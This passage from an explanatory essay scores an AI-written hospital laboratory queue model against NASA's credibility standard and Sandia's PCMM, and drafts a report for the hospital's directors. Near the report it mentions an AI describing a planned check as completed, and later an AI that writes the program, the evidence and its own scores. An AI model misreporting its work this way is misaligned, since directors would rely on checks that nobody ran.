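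A model receives a level's score only if it meets every condition for that level. NASA adds that a spacecraft model can't score above 3 for validation before the first mission, because there is no real flight to compare it with.

Under the standard, each project sets its own threshold for each factor, based on how critical the decision is and how mature the system and the model are, and reports any shortfall. NAFEMS's description of the standard as prescribing a level of checking for each risk level therefore doesn't match the current version.

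NASA requires a warning on results from outside a model's permitted uses or tested range. The warning must include which limit was exceeded, by how much, and the likely effect on the results. Decision-makers must also be told about missed acceptance criteria, broken assumptions, error messages and known defects. The report must give the uncertainty in numbers or words, or say that no estimate is available.

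Zang and colleagues report that project managers wanted to keep that last option, while many researchers would have abolished it. The managers seem right, because an engineer who has to supply a figure may invent one, and "unknown" is useful information.

### What the handbook says about AI

The February 2026 edition of NASA's handbook has a short section on AI that serves as the model itself, produces inputs for a model or automates part of the modelling work. When an AI model predicts how a real system will respond, NASA wants engineers to assess it much as they would a statistical model. They should check where the training data came from, how the developers built and trained the model, and how well it predicts data not used in training.

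NASA considers the choice of training data perhaps the most important evidence. The data should include abnormal conditions. A neural network that learned to predict laboratory waits from a year without breakdowns would have little basis for predicting waits on a morning with one. Engineers should also check whether the data contain coincidental patterns or are "too clean" to prepare the AI for noisy inputs.

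They often can't get this evidence. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, may still keep the training data private. NASA acknowledges that this can make evaluation difficult or impossible.

The laboratory plan differs because the AI wrote an ordinary queue program, which anyone can read and test without knowing what the AI learned from. The usual eleven factors therefore still apply, but none of them specifically covers whether the program matches the request. That check probably fits best under level 1 of validation, which requires a clear intended use and a conceptual model that addresses it. Until somebody has compared the program with the request, its validation score should stay at 0.

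### Sandia's maturity model

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, published a different scale in 2007, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM). Pilch, Oberkampf and Trucano, in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for computational modeling and simulation*, designed it for programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature vary over space and time. It has six elements, each with four levels of maturity. For the earlier simulation of a current pushing on an underwater pipe, they would raise questions like these:

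| Element | Question about the pipe |
|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Does the simulated pipe have barnacles? |
| Physics and material fidelity | Do the equations describe this kind of flow? |
| Code verification | Does the program get known answers right? |
| Solution verification | Is the grid fine enough? |
| Model validation | Does the predicted force match the sensor? |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | How much does the force change if the current is faster? |

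The main difference is that NASA's scores go to a decision-maker along with a particular result, while the PCMM is more of a planning tool for the people doing the modelling. Swiler and Knupp explain in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* that a team can set target levels for an application, compare them with the levels it has reached, and use the gaps to decide where to spend money and effort. They also insist that any discussion of the levels include the supporting evidence. The PCMM does not assess whether the predictions are accurate enough for the application.

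An engineer with a flow simulation may well prefer the PCMM, because it separates errors in geometry from errors in physics. It suits the laboratory less well, because a queue has no geometry. One of the plan's main weaknesses was also the origin of its input data, and the PCMM has no separate element for that.

### Scoring the laboratory plan

Suppose the AI delivered its one-analyser plan with a program, tests against exact answers, a study of how the result depends on the analyser's speed and the daily average, and a record of every version.

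The manager then carried out the checks. A new count put the morning rush at 15 samples an hour rather than 14, and staff began scanning each sample as soon as it reached the delivery tray. After these corrections, the model predicted a mean morning wait of 45 minutes with one analyser. The measured mean over 36 new mornings was 49 minutes.

The table uses the manager's thresholds to score the AI's original claim that one analyser is enough, and then the manager's claim that a second analyser of the same type would end the morning queue.

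| Factor | Threshold | As delivered | After the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | 2 | 1: an informal figure for the analyser's speed | 3: staff timed 100 samples |
| Verification | 3 | 3: tests with exact answers | 3: the same tests on the new version |
| Validation | 3 | 0: nobody examined the assumptions | 2: waits match with one analyser |
| Development review | 1 | 0: none | 1: informal review by a colleague |
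| Development management | 1 | 1: a record of versions | 1: no change |
| Use assessment | 2 | 0: steady arrivals don't suit the question | 2: a new use, but within the program's limits |
| Input pedigree | 3 | 1: a daily average | 3: hourly counts |
| Uncertainty | 2 | 3: calculated from all known sources | 3: now includes hourly arrivals |
| Robustness | 2 | 3: speed and daily average varied | 3: hourly arrivals varied too |
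| Use review | 1 | 0: none | 1: informal review by a colleague |
| Use management | 1 | 1: a record of runs | 1: no change |

A review by another AI model would not have raised the review scores, because NASA defines a peer review as one by people of equal technical standing. The 3 for uncertainty is also less reassuring than it looks, because it covers all *known* sources of uncertainty and nobody knew about the morning rush.

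After the checks, only validation falls short of its threshold. The hospital has never run two analysers, so, like NASA before a first flight, it has no results from real operation to compare with the model's.

Averaging the scores would hide this. The scores as delivered average 1.2. If a team improved the original plan without visiting the laboratory, and raised verification, uncertainty, robustness and both management factors to 4, the average would rise to 2.0. The checked plan averages 2.1, so the two would look about equally credible, even though the team's plan would still have a 0 for validation and recommend a single analyser.

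The 2008 version of the standard required an overall score, but NASA now advises against combining the factors at all. Reporting only the lowest score would have exposed the 0. But it would give the checked plan a 1 for its informal reviews and record-keeping, and the directors would not learn that the second machine is the untested part.

### A report for the directors

For a decision of this size, the report can fit on one page. The warning goes first.

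| | |
|---|---|
| **Warning** | We have tested the model with one analyser, and this report uses it to predict waits with two. The effect is probably small. Even if two machines together handled only 14 samples an hour instead of 20, the model gives a mean wait of 13 minutes on the busiest mornings we tested. |
| **Claim** | One analyser cannot meet the doctors' 20-minute limit, since the measured mean morning wait is 49 minutes. A second should end the morning queue. |
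| **Tested range** | 36 ordinary mornings with one analyser, 12 to 16 arrivals an hour and no breakdowns. |
| **Estimated error** | With one analyser, the predicted mean is 4 minutes too low (95% interval: 1 to 7), which is within our 10-minute allowance. We have no measured error for two analysers. |
| **Untested assumptions** | Staff keep both machines loaded. Neither machine stops during the rush. If one is out of action all morning, expect waits of about 49 minutes again. |
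| **Limits on use** | Use these figures only for mornings with up to 16 arrivals an hour. Do not use them to plan for the new clinic, which would raise the rush to 20. |
| **Evidence** | Validation scores 2 against a threshold of 3. The other ten factors meet their thresholds. |
| **Authorship** | An AI system wrote the program. The laboratory manager ran the checks, and a colleague reviewed them informally. |
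| **Recommendation** | Rent a second analyser for three months, log the waits, and buy it if the mean stays under 20 minutes. |

NASA also recommends including dissenting technical opinions. If a senior technician expects repeat tests to use up much of the second machine's time, the directors should read that in the report before deciding whether to buy the machine.

An AI can draft such a page in seconds, but the manager should trace every "tested" to a test that somebody ran, because the AI can easily describe a planned check as completed.

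### Objections to the scales

ESRD complains that a team can comply with a standard without establishing how large its errors are. The complaint also applies to maturity levels, which mostly record what the team did. But NASA's higher levels also require good results. For verification, level 3 requires all important errors to meet the project's requirements, and for validation, it requires predictions to "compare favorably" with measurements by criteria the project has recorded.

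This is only a partial answer, because the project writes those criteria. A manager who allowed an error of 60 minutes could give even the steady-arrivals model a good score for its predicted waits. NASA's minimum for a favourable comparison is that the two uncertainty ranges overlap, a test that vague predictions pass more easily. A validation score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the allowed error and the measured error.

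The scores are also partly subjective. The original plan has a 3 for robustness in the table because the AI varied the analyser's speed and the daily average. A stricter assessor could give it a 2, since the input that mattered most, the hourly pattern, was missing.

Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, call credibility assessment subjective and note that it relies on modellers' reports of their own work. They consider this a serious weakness when an outside supplier delivers the model. The weakness is at least as serious when one AI writes the program, the evidence and the scores.

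In *Evaluation and Demonstration of Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification (PCMQ) Method*, Lane, Gorman and colleagues say expert judgment may be enough to decide whether software is fit for a familiar nuclear application, but not for a first-of-a-kind reactor. They evaluate a method that puts numbers on this judgment. Numbers can make assessors more consistent, but they can't make up for the lack of experience with a new kind of reactor.

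NASA's best protection is the top level of its technical review, which requires outside reviewers to score the evidence and reproduce the outcomes themselves. Few hospitals would pay for that. A cheaper option is for two people to score the plan separately and discuss only the factors they scored differently.

A harder problem arises when several models feed into one another. Suppose one model forecasts 14 arrivals an hour when the truth is 15, and another estimates that the analyser takes 6 minutes a sample when it takes 6.3. The first error alone would make the predicted wait of 36 minutes too low by 9 minutes, and the second alone by about 6, both within the allowance. Together they make it about 16 minutes too low, which exceeds the allowance even though each model could deserve a good score.

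NASA applies the standard to each model and then to the linked whole. This works if someone can test the whole, but Barbedienne and colleagues note that the necessary measurements often don't exist, particularly early in a design or when suppliers can't share test data. They also found no established framework for combining the parts' scores into a score for the whole. They suggest replacing one part at a time with a cruder version to see how much the final answer changes. This shows which parts most affect the answer, but not whether those parts are accurate. In the laboratory, replacing the 14-an-hour rush with a steady 9 cuts the predicted wait from 36 minutes to zero, so the arrivals model should get most of the scrutiny.

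### Do scores improve decisions?

Zang and colleagues' account of the early use of NASA's standard mostly covers the time and money it required and how engineers received it. For Ares I-X, a test rocket that flew in 2009, one engineer read the standard, scored the models and prepared a 20-slide briefing in about a day. Lockheed Martin, which was building the Orion spacecraft, estimated that the standard would add a few percent to its modelling costs. The first assessment on Orion required considerable learning, and later ones took much less time.

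Engineers still resisted the scale. Some felt that it challenged their credibility. Modellers objected most to a factor that scored people's qualifications, even though that factor strongly influenced decision-makers. The current version of the standard still requires a report to state qualifications but no longer scores them. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory supported the standard's requirements but opposed the scale, preferring an optional checklist. Its project managers wanted to see the raw data.

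NASA defends its worksheet for modellers by citing research on checklists in aviation and surgery, including a 2009 study that associated them with fewer deaths and complications among patients. The analogy supports a list of questions better than a set of scores. A surgical checklist reminds a team of steps it might forget, which a score from 0 to 4 doesn't do by itself. Researchers can also count the results of using a checklist over thousands of operations, but NASA's missions are too few and too different for a similar count.

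There are fairly good reasons to ask the questions, but the scores are useful mainly because they make gaps easy to see. Neither Zang and colleagues nor the handbook compares decisions made with scores against decisions made without them. A hospital that uses many AI-written plans could collect some evidence itself by recording each plan's scores before acting and its prediction error afterwards. If plans that scored 3 for validation turned out no more accurate than plans that scored 1, the directors should stop relying on the scores.
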